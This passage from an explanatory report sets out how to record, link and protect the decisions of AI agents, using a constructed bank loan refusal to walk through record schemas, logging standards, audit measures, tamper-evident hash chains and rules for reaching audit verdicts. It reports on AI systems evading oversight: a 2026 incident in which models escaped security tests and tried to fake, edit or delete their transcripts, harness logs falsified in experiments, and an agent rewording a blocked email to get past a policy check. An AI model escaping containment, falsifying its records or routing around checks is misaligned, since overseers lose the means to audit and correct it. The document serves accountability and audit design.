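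| Defect | Variants | Caught by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer to one of the ten questions emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field deleted that this type of decision requires | 23 | 0 |
| Two parts of the record made inconsistent | 30 | 0 |

Three further checks caught the other 113, which was guaranteed because Brandes had written each check for one of these kinds of defect. The schema's score of 51 out of 164 cannot be generalized to real records either, because Brandes chose how many defects of each kind to plant.

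Brandes took a record and blanked all 19 fields that answer the ten questions, and the schema still accepted it. An organisation can therefore report that all its records are "schema-valid" even if they answer none of the ten questions.

Two other synthetic records passed all four checks. In one, Brandes had changed a reviewer's dissenting vote on the dataset label to agreement, and nothing in the record revealed the change. In the other, a system had flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began. Software missed the mistake, but a reader who applies the rule to the listed evidence will find it, because the record gives an expected start date later than the change.

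### How platforms fill in a required record

The EU's Digital Services Act makes some real decision records public. Under Article 17, a hosting service that restricts somebody's content or account must send that person a statement of reasons. Online platforms also submit their statements, without personal data, to the European Commission's public database. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements on 16 November 2026.

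Brandes compared the database schema's 35 fields with the ten questions. The fields fully cover four of them: the material, who decided, the rule, and the resulting status. They partly cover two more. They identify the content and the source of any complaint, but no separate field records what somebody claimed about the content. The only limit a platform can state is that it does not consider the content illegal.

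The schema has no field for the remaining four: why the matter was unsettled, what must stay true, whether anyone can re-derive the decision, and how to challenge it. The last gap is less serious because Article 17 requires the statement sent to the user to explain the possibilities for redress. Brandes examined only the public version.

Brandes then went through the list of platforms in random order and took one statement from each of 25, including Reddit, Airbnb and Twitch. All 25 statements made clear who had decided and what restriction followed. The schema has a field for explaining why the content falls under the rule, but 18 of the statements gave no such reason anywhere in their free text, though Brandes had expected most platforms to use the field properly. Most of the 18 repeated the general ground, described the process or named no rule. One of the few specific statements concerned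 a browser extension removed for requesting two named permissions that it did not use.

Platforms could have used free text to make up for the schema's four gaps, but only two statements touched on any of them. One platform wrote "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. Another admitted to copying the date of its decision into the field for the date of the content so that the upload would go through.

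These figures are rough. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, but no independent person has repeated the work. Brandes adopted a stricter reading of the grading rule partway through and reports both results, with 18 statements lacking a specific reason under the original reading and 24 under the stricter one. Almost all the statements came from a single day. Brandes wrote the questions, the record format, the checks and the planted defects alone. Nobody has tested whether people who read such records challenge decisions more successfully. The main evidence for the ten questions is therefore the removal test, which a bank can repeat on its own decisions.

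The platforms' habits are still a useful warning. If the bank makes "reason for refusal" a mandatory field, busy staff and software will enter something, whether or not it explains the decision. Brandes suggests comparing records to find template text, which software can do. The bank could flag any reason that appears word for word in hundreds of refusals and have somebody read a sample.

### What different kinds of system can supply

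A record can contain only what the system and its users make available. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, starts from that end. The problem there is that machine-learning software, rule engines, monitoring tools and governance documents each keep their own traces, and no common format ties them to a single decision. Solozobov's schema collects them in six parts:

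| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Decision context | Inputs, their sources and versions, and what triggered the decision |
| Decision logic | The rules, model or policy applied, and the output |
| Decision boundary | Other systems that fed into the decision or will use it |
| Quality indicators | Confidence, completeness of the data, level of risk |
| Human override record | Whether a person overruled the system, who, and why |
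| Temporal metadata | Time, sequence number, and hashes that link each record to the previous one |

The schema and Brandes's list both cover the material, the decider, the rule and the result. The schema also includes matters not directly covered by the ten questions, such as the model's confidence. If credit officer 0417 had counted the allowance and approved the loan, the record would have to show the agent's original refusal, the new result, the time of the change, and the officer's identity and reasons. But the schema has no field for what a decision does not establish or for how to challenge it. The bank would benefit from taking the override fields from Solozobov and these two missing fields from Brandes.

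Only ten fields are mandatory, and Solozobov offers three tiers of detail. A full record completes all six parts. A sampled record keeps the context and the timing but abbreviates the logic and quality indicators. A lightweight record keeps little more than the timing, the type of decision, the type of logic, the output, and whether a person overruled it. For the refused loan, a lightweight record would add little to the log entry above.

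In a companion paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) counts how many of the six parts each kind of system fills by construction, meaning without extra logging. Rule engines fill five, because their rules state the logic in readable form. Hybrids of rules and machine learning fill three, conventional machine-learning models with human oversight fill one, and AI agents fill none. Hybrids fill more parts than human-supervised models, even though they are more automated, because their rules leave behind explicit thresholds and reasons for escalating a case.

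Solozobov based this ranking on argument, rating 24 combinations of system and schema part without examining running systems, and some ratings depend heavily on definitions. In the companion paper, the logic of a conventional model counts as fully available because an organisation can store the model and run it again. According to the schema paper, however, logging alone cannot fill in the logic of a neural network.

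The score of zero also applies only to systems in which one agent breaks up a task and delegates the pieces to others. It excludes simpler agents with a fixed set of actions, which the constructed bank's agent may well be. Solozobov expects that agents that logged every delegation and each agent's permissions could partly fill four of the six parts, so a score of zero does not mean that nothing is recoverable.

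A first, very small measurement is more encouraging. In *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, Solozobov (2026) ran a program over sample traces from six sets of tools and protocols for building or monitoring agents, including ones from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The program looked for seven properties, such as the inputs, the operator's identity, the policy and the action. Two to six of the seven were fully recoverable, depending on the toolkit. The program found the action in every case but never found the model's reasoning.

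In three of the pilot's six examples, the trace contained no evidence of the policy behind the action, so a deployer should check for that first. If the bank's toolkit has the same gap, its records will show that the agent refused the loan but not that it applied edition 7, unless the bank adds that field. The pilot cannot show which toolkit is best, because it used one hand-made example per toolkit and one person was responsible for the classification.

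## Capturing what an AI agent did

Software must record a field such as the policy edition while the agent is working, because much of what an agent handles exists only in memory and disappears when the task ends. The bank could put all its recording code in the agent's own program, but a fault in that program might then disable the logging too. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a separate layer, the agent mesh, through which agents, tools, data sources and human reviewers exchange requests. The mesh enforces the application's rules and writes the audit events. It cannot record anything that doesn't pass through it, such as how the agent's program assembled a prompt, so the bank needs to record in several places.

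### One loan application, event by event

For the constructed refusal, application 48213, the bank could capture events in these places:

| Event | Where to capture it | What the entry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the context | The agent's program | The exact text, and the edition and hash of each document |
| Model call | The code that calls the model | Model requested, model that answered, settings, output |
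| Tool call | A gateway between the agent and its tools | Tool, arguments, result, rules checked |
| Retry | The same gateway | Every attempt, and why the earlier one failed |
| Delegation | The software that passes work between agents | Who asked whom for what, with what permissions, and the answer |
| Human approval | The credit officers' software | Who decided, when, and which version of the refusal they saw |

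The context is everything the model receives in one call, including the bank's instructions, extracts from documents and the results of earlier steps. Search software often selects only a few passages of a long document, so an entry reading "lending policy, edition 7" would not prove that the model received rule 12. The bank needs to store either the passages themselves or a copy of the policy with a note of which passages the software selected.

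Many developers record model calls in formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields of a span, the record of one operation. It requires only two fields in every case, the type of operation and the provider. It recommends, but does not require, recording the name of the model that produced the response, which may be more specific than the name in the request. Its example values are `gpt-4` for the request and `gpt-4-0613` for the response.

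Recording instructions, inputs and outputs is opt-in, and OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal data. A bank that kept the defaults would have 12 entries for this refusal, perhaps with times and text lengths, but no record of the €200 allowance the decision depended on. The conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, so the bank should note which version its software follows.

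A model cannot fetch a credit report itself. It produces text that names a tool and its arguments, and ordinary software carries out the request. Judging what happened requires the arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run computer infrastructure, gives the example of a command that sets how many copies of a program are running. The command is routine, but with the argument zero it shuts the program down. At the bank, a request for a credit report can look normal even when its arguments contain another customer's number.

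The same design has a gateway that logs every tool call, the decision to allow or refuse it, and an identifier that links the call to the rest of the task. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a similar checkpoint that records the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique operation identifier. That policy governs what the agent may do, so the bank must record the version of its lending policy separately. The bank should also keep what the tool returned, because the credit agency may have changed its file by month 18.

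Suppose the first request to the credit agency times out and the second succeeds. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a pattern in which software writes one entry before an action, another after it, and another if it fails. Without the entry written beforehand, a crash halfway through the action might leave no trace.

Retrying after a timeout is harmless, but some other retries are not. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the content, and a person approves the new version. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell a run in which nothing was blocked from an attempt to get round the rule.

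The bank's agent also makes one fixed hand-off, passing the payslip to a second agent that only reads documents. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) observes that existing policy engines keep only one member of a chain of delegation, typically the most recent caller. The log would then show that the reading agent opened a payslip, but not on whose behalf. Tallam would keep the whole chain and limit each agent to the permissions that everyone above it also holds. If the loan agent may not open medical files, no agent it delegates to may open them either.

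The last event, credit officer 0417's confirmation, happens in software that the agent doesn't run. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, warns that a click on a screen is not authorisation by itself. Software must tie the click to a permission that an authorisation server issues and that others can verify. This would close the gap in Zhao's example, where somebody approved an email only in a chat window.

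### Linking the events

These entries end up in several systems, and an investigator has to be able to join them. In OpenTelemetry, all the spans of one task share a trace identifier. Each span also has its own identifier and that of the span that started it, so software can rebuild the tree of steps. A tool's answer repeats the identifier of its request, so an investigator can match them even when two tools run at once. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the data source it used.

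An applicant will quote the application number, not a trace identifier, so the bank should write number 48213 into every span and copy the trace identifier into the decision record. The number also links the trace to events outside it, such as an officer's confirmation several hours later. Identifiers are safer than timestamps for this purpose because, if two systems' clocks differ by a few seconds, a letter may appear to have gone out before the officer approved it.

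Engineers often keep only a sample of traces, which is enough for finding slow software. If the bank kept one trace in a hundred at random, there would be a 99% chance that it had not kept the trace for this refusal.

Nian and colleagues point out another gap in traces, which record what each step did but not what it relied on. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, is designed to express such dependencies. Its three basic elements are entities, such as documents; activities, which use and generate entities; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. In PROV terms, the refusal is an entity that the twelfth model call generated. The call used the payslip figures and edition 7 of the policy, and it was associated with the loan agent, which acted on behalf of the bank.

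The bank can generate much of a PROV description from its spans if they identify the documents. However, "used" in PROV means only that the document was an input to the activity, so it doesn't prove that rule 12 influenced the model's answer.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues offer a way to judge whether this logging is enough. They expect an audit to produce a five-part verdict, and for each part they name one property the system must have and two ways to measure it.

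| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields that survive for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases observed, such as retries and approvals; total size of the phases missed |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay before a violation can be determined |
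| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the evidence be trusted? | Level of protection against alteration, from none to digital signatures; time needed to verify it |

A log can fail on one dimension and do well on the others. A bank might log every action in full but leave out the officer's review, so an auditor could recover the actions but not their context. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure of lifecycle coverage has a weakness here. If the log has no review phase, the auditor cannot tell whether nobody reviewed the refusal or nobody recorded the review. To settle this, the software may need to log the start and end of each phase, and to record any phase it skipped.

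The two measures of action recoverability have simple formulas. Let S_rel be the set of actions that matter, and S_cov the subset for which the record holds at least one field. The action coverage rate is:

ACR = |S_cov| / |S_rel|

For each action s, let F_obs(s) be the fields needed to reconstruct its outward effect, and F̂(s) the fields that the record preserves. Record fidelity is the average, over the actions in S_cov, of the share of needed fields that survive:

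RF = average of |F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| / |F_obs(s)|

Record fidelity does not measure whether the fields are true, so an entry with a false income figure scores as well as one with the correct figure.

### A good score and an undecidable rule

Suppose the bank decides that eight actions matter in the hypothetical refusal, and that each needs six fields: time, actor, tool, arguments, result and authorisation. Suppose also that its log format has no column for authorisation.

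| Action | In the log? | Fields present |
|---|---|---|
| Read the application form | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Request the credit report, first attempt | No | None |
| Request the credit report, second attempt | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Retrieve the lending policy | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Delegate the payslip to the reading agent | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Open the payslip | Yes | 5 of 6 |
| Confirm the refusal (officer 0417) | No | None |
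| Send the letter | Yes | 5 of 6 |

The log contains six of the eight actions, so coverage is 0.75. Those six entries hold 30 of their 36 required fields, so record fidelity is 0.83. The fidelity score excludes the two missing actions, so a reader who sees only that score may think the log is more complete than it is. Across all eight actions, the bank has 30 of the 48 required fields, or 62.5%.

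Suppose the applicant asks whether the bank followed its rule that a credit officer must approve every refusal before the letter goes out. The log doesn't include the officer's confirmation, and the entry for the letter doesn't record who authorised it, so neither the bank nor the applicant can use the log to show whether the bank complied.

This is an instance of the formal result on which Nian and colleagues base their case for early design. Let π be a rule that a machine can check, F_π the fields it needs, and S_π the steps whose entries could help to decide it. If some field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π, the result is ⊥ (undecidable), because the rule is decidable only if the recorded fields together include all of F_π. The gap affects every rule that needs the missing field, for every application.

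The scores would not have shown this. If the format had dropped the result column and kept authorisation, record fidelity would still be 0.83, but the entry for the letter could have identified officer 0417 and the time of approval. A bank should therefore test each of its rules against the log format before the agent goes live, and treat the average scores as a rough guide.

The definition of undecidable is slightly too strict, because an incomplete record can sometimes prove a breach. If the officers' software was switched off from the refusal until the letter went out, no officer could have approved the refusal, so the bank broke its rule regardless of who was supposed to approve. The proposition also covers only structural rules such as "approval before dispatch". Adding columns to the record would not let a machine decide whether the bank treated the applicant fairly.

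Coverage is also hard to measure. The bank chooses which actions count, so it can raise its score by shortening the list. It also has to find out about actions missing from its log, which usually requires a second source, such as the credit agency's log of requests. Nian and colleagues call an execution auditable when seven of the ten measures pass set thresholds, but they give no guidance on where to set them.

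### Evidence from code and from running systems

Nian and colleagues scanned six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, with Agent Audit, a program from their group that analyzes code without running it. Agent Audit reported 617 security findings and classed 269 as critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it.

These are security flaws rather than missing log fields, so they are only indirect evidence about record-keeping. The paper argues that a system with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, which is plausible. The count also needs care, since only 134 findings were in the program's highest confidence tier. When the group scanned another project, OpenClaw, with a later version of the program, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's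 deliberate approach to plug-ins, so the rate may not apply to the other six projects. The scan is a reason to inspect an agent's code before buying it, but it provides little evidence of how many deployed agents keep adequate records.

The evidence on speed is more direct. Aegis, the group's checkpoint for tool calls, had a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive calls. The delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds in 95% of cases and 23.1 milliseconds in 99%. By comparison, a single model call typically takes one to 30 seconds.

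False alarms could take up more of the bank's time than the checks themselves. With 12 checks on each of 10,000 applications a day, Aegis's 1.2% error rate on harmless calls would mean 1,440 wrongly stopped calls a day, and staff would have to deal with many of them. The bank could avoid this by having the checkpoint record every call but block only a few dangerous kinds.

Aegis captures the tool, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision. It also records which component made the call and in which session, but not the full chain of delegation behind it, which makes responsibility harder to trace. The bank would have to add the link between its loan agent and the agent that reads payslips.

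### When the log is missing

An agent's text is often kept longer than the log. When somebody pastes the text into an email or a report, the information about which agent wrote it is lost. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an auditor could recover that information from the text alone.

The method is a form of watermarking. Each agent has a secret key. As the agent generates text, software slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word or word fragment in a pattern that depends on the key. The shift is too small to notice in any one word but adds up over a passage. The auditor has a register of all the keys. To check a text, the auditor slides a window along it, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

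The group tried this on conversations among four to six agents, arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, while language models guessing from the wording alone managed at most about 32%. Two existing watermarks, adapted to the task, reached 74% to 84%, so much of the benefit comes from watermarking in general. The new method had a clearer lead in recovering the order in which agents contributed. On arithmetic and school mathematics problems, the method did not significantly affect the quality of the answers.

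A second experiment was closer to a real investigation. The group took transcripts of failed tasks, removed the agents' names, and asked which agent had caused the failure. Three standard methods of analysis were right in 0% to 4% of cases without the watermark and in 22% to 24% with it. With names intact and no watermark, the same methods found the responsible agent in only 35% to 54% of cases, which suggests that even a good log is often not enough to assign blame correctly.

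The method also has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that all the agents cooperate, and they note that heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal. They did not test the method against attempts to remove or forge the signal. A bank that rents its model over the internet may be unable to alter word probabilities.

For the refused loan, a watermark might show that the reading agent wrote the sentence about the allowance, but it could not show the arguments of a tool call, the edition of the policy or the officer's approval.

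### Who has to do the logging

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. The report divides up the work of logging, and its auditability principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards.

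Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. They should also let users inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should adapt the logging to their own use, protect the logs against tampering, and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever operates the orchestration layer (the software that assigns and coordinates their work) must keep the records consistent across agents and organisations.

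This division is sensible, but it isn't binding and doesn't specify which fields to log. In the constructed case, the supplier would have to make it possible to log the hand-off of the payslip, and the bank would have to switch that logging on and protect the logs. If the supplier also hosts the software that coordinates the two agents, the supplier becomes responsible for linking their records, and the bank should say so in the contract. The principle gives the underlying model's provider no separate duty, even though that provider may be the only company that knows which version was used.

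### The IETF draft's minimum fields

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is more specific. The July version, which the IETF (2026) hosts, requires enough monitoring to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authority afterwards. Every audit event must record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and whether the system authorised it
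- the time, and an identifier linking the event to its transaction or request
- any security assessment or risk level that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access or other remedy, and its cause

The list would help the bank with the question of authority. It includes the party behind the agent, which many logs omit, and a linking identifier that would let an investigator join the gateway's entries to the credit agency's. But it leaves out the prompt, the model version, the tool's arguments and results, and the reasons for the decision. Under the draft, the access policy should have versions, but the list does not require an event to record which version applied.

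These omissions make sense in a document about identity and permissions, and the draft separately recommends that operators be able to reconstruct the whole chain of a task. Still, a bank that logged only the seven fields could show that the loan agent had permission to request a credit report at 14:07, but not whose report it requested, what debts the report listed or which lending rule the agent applied.

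The draft may also change. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a successor. A separate proposal before the IETF would go further by linking what the user intended, how the task was delegated, what the system authorised and what the agent then did. Its rationale is that existing audit tools often capture isolated events.

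## Making the record trustworthy

The bank writes, stores and produces its own log, so an applicant who contests a refusal has reason to doubt it. Agents can also threaten the evidence. *A Black box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from internal security tests and reached other organisations' systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts to fake, edit or delete the agents' transcripts.

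Cryptography can protect the integrity of a log with little computation. Ensuring that the log is complete is harder, because no calculation on its entries can reveal an entry that nobody wrote.

### Chaining, signing and lodging a checkpoint

The basic method is decades old. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a cheap way to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later capture. The attacker could not read the entries written before the capture, or change or destroy them without detection. A modern version has three steps:

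1. Software hashes each entry together with the hash of the previous entry, which links the entries into a hash chain.
2. It signs the latest hash with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one.
3. It sends the signed hash to an outside party, such as a timestamping service, which keeps it or certifies when it arrived. This lodged hash is a checkpoint.

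In symbols, as *No Decision Without a Record* gives it, the hash of entry i is:

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the entry in a fixed format, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The format must be fixed because the same facts in a different order would produce a different hash.

This example uses three entries from the hypothetical refusal, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. After the complaint, someone at the bank could change the applicant's recorded existing debt payments from €700 to €900 a month. That would raise total payments from 42% to 50% of income and make a borderline refusal look clear-cut.

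| Entry | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Credit report shows debt payments of €700 | 3fa1 | c07e |
| 2. Agent refuses application 48213 | 91b4 | 5d22 |
| 3. Officer 0417 confirms the refusal | e860 | 1a9f |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 1, anyone who recomputes the chain will find that none of the three stored hashes matches. A more careful forger also replaces all three hashes, which makes the chain consistent. If the forger has the bank's signing key, the new signature is valid. But the forged chain ends in 1a9f, which doesn't match the e860 still stored in the checkpoint.

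In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested three layers of tamper detection by altering a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it. Hashing the entries in sealed batches exposed those changes too. Neither method exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of the history and shows them to different people, because each version was internally consistent. Comparing the versions with hashes stored outside the system exposed the fork every time.

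The bank can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last checkpoint, which would be about 5,000 model calls on average if checkpoints are hourly. This hardly matters for a complaint that arrives after 18 months, since the bank would have had to forge the entry within an hour of the refusal, before it knew that anyone would complain. A drawback of the chain is that lawfully deleting personal data breaks it, just as forgery does.

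### Checking one entry among 66 million

An auditor with only a hash chain would have to work through every later entry to check the refusal against a recent checkpoint, about 66 million entries by month 18. A Merkle tree avoids this. Software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. The bank lodges the root as its checkpoint.

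If the tree has eight entries, the bank can prove that entry 3 belongs to it by supplying the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and compares the result with the lodged root. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 26 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte, are enough for 66 million entries. The auditor doesn't need to see any other applicant's entries.

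*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted Merkle trees, which had long protected fixed collections of data, to a log that keeps growing. On a log of 80 million events, the prototype produced a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. The paper also showed how to prove that a later root extends an earlier one. An auditor who holds the roots for January and February can ask the bank to prove that February's log still contains every January entry unchanged. If the bank has rolled its log back and started again, it can't produce that proof. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites, works on the same principle and protects billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

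Crosby and Wallach insist that somebody has to ask for these proofs. If an operator knows that nobody will examine a checkpoint, it can tamper with whatever that checkpoint covers. Their method detects tampering but cannot restore a log that the bank has destroyed.

### An intact log can be incomplete or false

Entries can disappear by accident. *No Decision Without a Record* tested a program that approves or blocks an agent's tool calls and records each decision in a hash chain. In one configuration, the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Across five runs, database crashes erased seven decisions that the program had already announced, at least one in each run. All five chains still passed verification, because losing the latest entries shortens a chain without breaking the links between the remaining ones.

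The same program lost no decisions in 70 runs, which included 13 kinds of fault, when it wrote each decision to disk before answering. This limited one customer organisation to about 58 decisions a second on a laptop, but the hypothetical bank's agent averages only 1.4 model calls a second. The log also contained decisions whose answers had arrived too late or not at all, so an entry that reads "allowed" doesn't prove that the action took place.

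A log can also be false from the moment software writes it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run an agent and usually write its log. They added a hash chain to one harness's log, then made the harness write false entries in 28 runs, omitting a reply from the model in half of them and adding a sentence the model had never produced in the other half. The chain verified in every run, but a second log that recorded the traffic between harness and model from outside exposed all 28 falsifications.

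That was an easy test, because the group knew what it had falsified. On records new to its program, comparison with the outside log exposed 109 of 115 alterations in one set and 64 of 66 in another. False alarms are harder to judge. In the first set, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the group extended its list of exceptions. In the second, for which the group had fixed every rule beforehand, the comparison flagged none of 84 clean records.

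Careful reading is a poor substitute for checking a record against an outside log. When three people read each altered record without the log, a majority of them recognised the alteration in 37% of cases. The language model that raised the fewest false alarms detected 49% of the alterations.

Dai and colleagues also found gaps that nobody had planted. A widely used harness, SWE-agent, left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs, mostly because it rejected replies that contained several calls and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made that assessment from the source code, and a model from another company reached the same conclusion.

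### Three verdicts on a claim

A proof by Zhao shows why a better seal could not have exposed the omissions. It covers claims about many actions, such as the bank's claim that a person reviews every refusal.

Suppose a bank officer must already approve each refusal before the letter goes out, and the bank now also requires the approval to name the application and contain a hash of the letter. An auditor wants to know whether every refusal letter the agent sent in a given month met this policy. There are three records: the agent's log, the approval log written by the officers' software, and the dispatch log of the system that sends the letters. Other teams run the approval and dispatch systems.

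An auditor can reach three verdicts:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that at least one letter broke the policy. Where the breach is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported**, if there is evidence that the records cover every letter, and each letter met the policy.
- **Undecidable**, in every other case. The auditor must then name the missing record.

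The proof assumes that the audited party, here the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its own log but never records an action it did not take. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record what passes through their systems, and that the audited party can't alter or forge those records. Finally, it assumes that an approval from a signed-in account comes from the account's holder, and that a log treated as complete holds every event of its kind for the period.

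Zhao calls a rule for reaching verdicts sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The central result, the same-records lemma, is that a sound rule must return "undecidable" when two possible histories leave exactly the same records but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Because the records are the same, the rule gives the same verdict in both histories, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

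If the agent sent two refusal letters with approval and logged both, its log would be identical to one from a history in which it also sent a third letter without approval and didn't log it. An auditor who reads only that log therefore can't support the bank's claim, even if the bank has been honest.

Zhao derives three conditions from the lemma, each of which the evidence must meet before an auditor can support such a claim.

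**Coverage.** To show that no unapproved letter went out, the records must rule out one that nobody logged. They can do this only if any such letter would have changed an independent record. The dispatch log can serve as that record if every letter has to pass through the dispatch system.

**Approval tied to exact arguments.** The independent records must show that a person approved the details that give the action its effect. A click in the agent's own chat window is not enough if only the agent logs it. Nor is an entry showing that officer 0417 approved "a refusal" without naming the application. The hash of the letter is included because the agent could otherwise change the text after the officer had read it. One approval may cover a list of refusals, and Zhao warns that asking for a separate click for each one may encourage people to approve by habit. Neither kind of approval shows what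 the officer understood.

If the agent leaves a letter out of its log, the signatures on the other entries remain valid and the checkpoint still matches. So an outside party that holds only checkpoints of the log can prove that nobody has altered it since they were made, but not that it contains every letter. This also limits what a bank can conclude from a high score for evidence integrity in Nian and colleagues' scheme.

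*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments that reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a signed mandate that lists the tools an agent may use, the permitted values of their arguments, and the actions a person must confirm. A gateway checks every call against the mandate. Racioppi has not yet measured how well the system works.

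### Why one exception is enough

Refuting the bank's claim that every letter was approved takes much less evidence than supporting it. If the dispatch log shows that the agent sent a letter, and a complete approval log contains no approval for it, the claim is false, even if the bank has lost all its other files. To support the claim, the auditor has to rule out any unapproved letter, including one the agent never logged.

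The table applies Zhao's five states of evidence to the constructed bank. All the letters except the one for application 48213 are invented for comparison.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A. Settings only | The agent's settings require an officer's approval before it sends a letter | The claim is undecidable, because settings don't show which letters went out |
| B. Three records agree | For application 48213, the agent's log names an approval, the approval log shows that officer 0417 approved this refusal and this letter, and the dispatch log shows the same letter leaving later | This letter met the policy, but the claim depends on the others too |
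| C. A click without an approval | The agent's log shows a click in its chat window and the dispatch log shows the letter, but the complete approval log holds no approval | This letter broke the policy, so the claim is contradicted |
| D. A lost log | The agent's log names no approval for a letter, and the bank lost that hour of the approval log while moving to a new system | This letter is undecidable |
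| E. An extra letter | The agent's log verifies and lists three letters, but the dispatch log shows four from the agent's account, and no approval matches the fourth | The fourth letter is undecidable, because an employee may have used the same account |

The applicant needs only state B, because three matching records settle whether an officer approved this refusal. A regulator reviewing the whole month needs three matching records for every letter. In state D, Zhao would have the auditor report the lost log as a record-keeping failure, separately from the verdict. The bank can avoid state E by giving the agent an account that nobody else can use.

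The assumption that every recorded event happened is doubtful, because in half of the falsified runs in *Hearsay*, the harness recorded something that had never happened. Dropping this assumption makes more histories possible, so auditors still cannot support any claim they could not support before. However, it weakens any refutation that relies on the agent's own log to show that a letter went out. In that case, an auditor should look for the letter in the dispatch log.

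The three conditions are also necessary rather than sufficient, and Zhao has not tested the method on real records.

### Who is independent enough?

The bank's internal auditors may consider a dispatch log from another department independent of the team that runs the agent. The applicant is in dispute with the whole bank and may see no difference between that department and the team, so some of the evidence should come from outside the bank.

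When a bank's AI agent requests a credit report, the credit agency could supply part of the record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The credit agency's receipt would show that the bank's agent requested a report at a certain time. It would contain hashes of the request and the answer, so the bank would still have to keep the report itself. Figuera acknowledges that an agent that calls no service leaves no receipt, that a service could collude with the operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. Receipts also can't cover a bank officer's approval, because no outside service observes it.

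The model's provider could also keep a record. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's stored copies of 708 model calls, and every copy matched their outside log exactly. A bank could ask its provider to keep such copies, though they would cover only what passed between the agent and the model.

Independent observers can make omissions easier to find by numbering the events they record. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which observers outside the agent number events separately for each channel, such as model calls or tool calls. If the record jumps from entry 6 to entry 8, a reader can see that entry 7 is missing. The design cannot reveal events on a channel that nobody observes.

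### A blockchain or an ordinary third party

A checkpoint needs to be kept somewhere the bank does not control. Some designs use a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single company can rewrite it. Others use a timestamping service or a public log.

| Design | Outside party | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|
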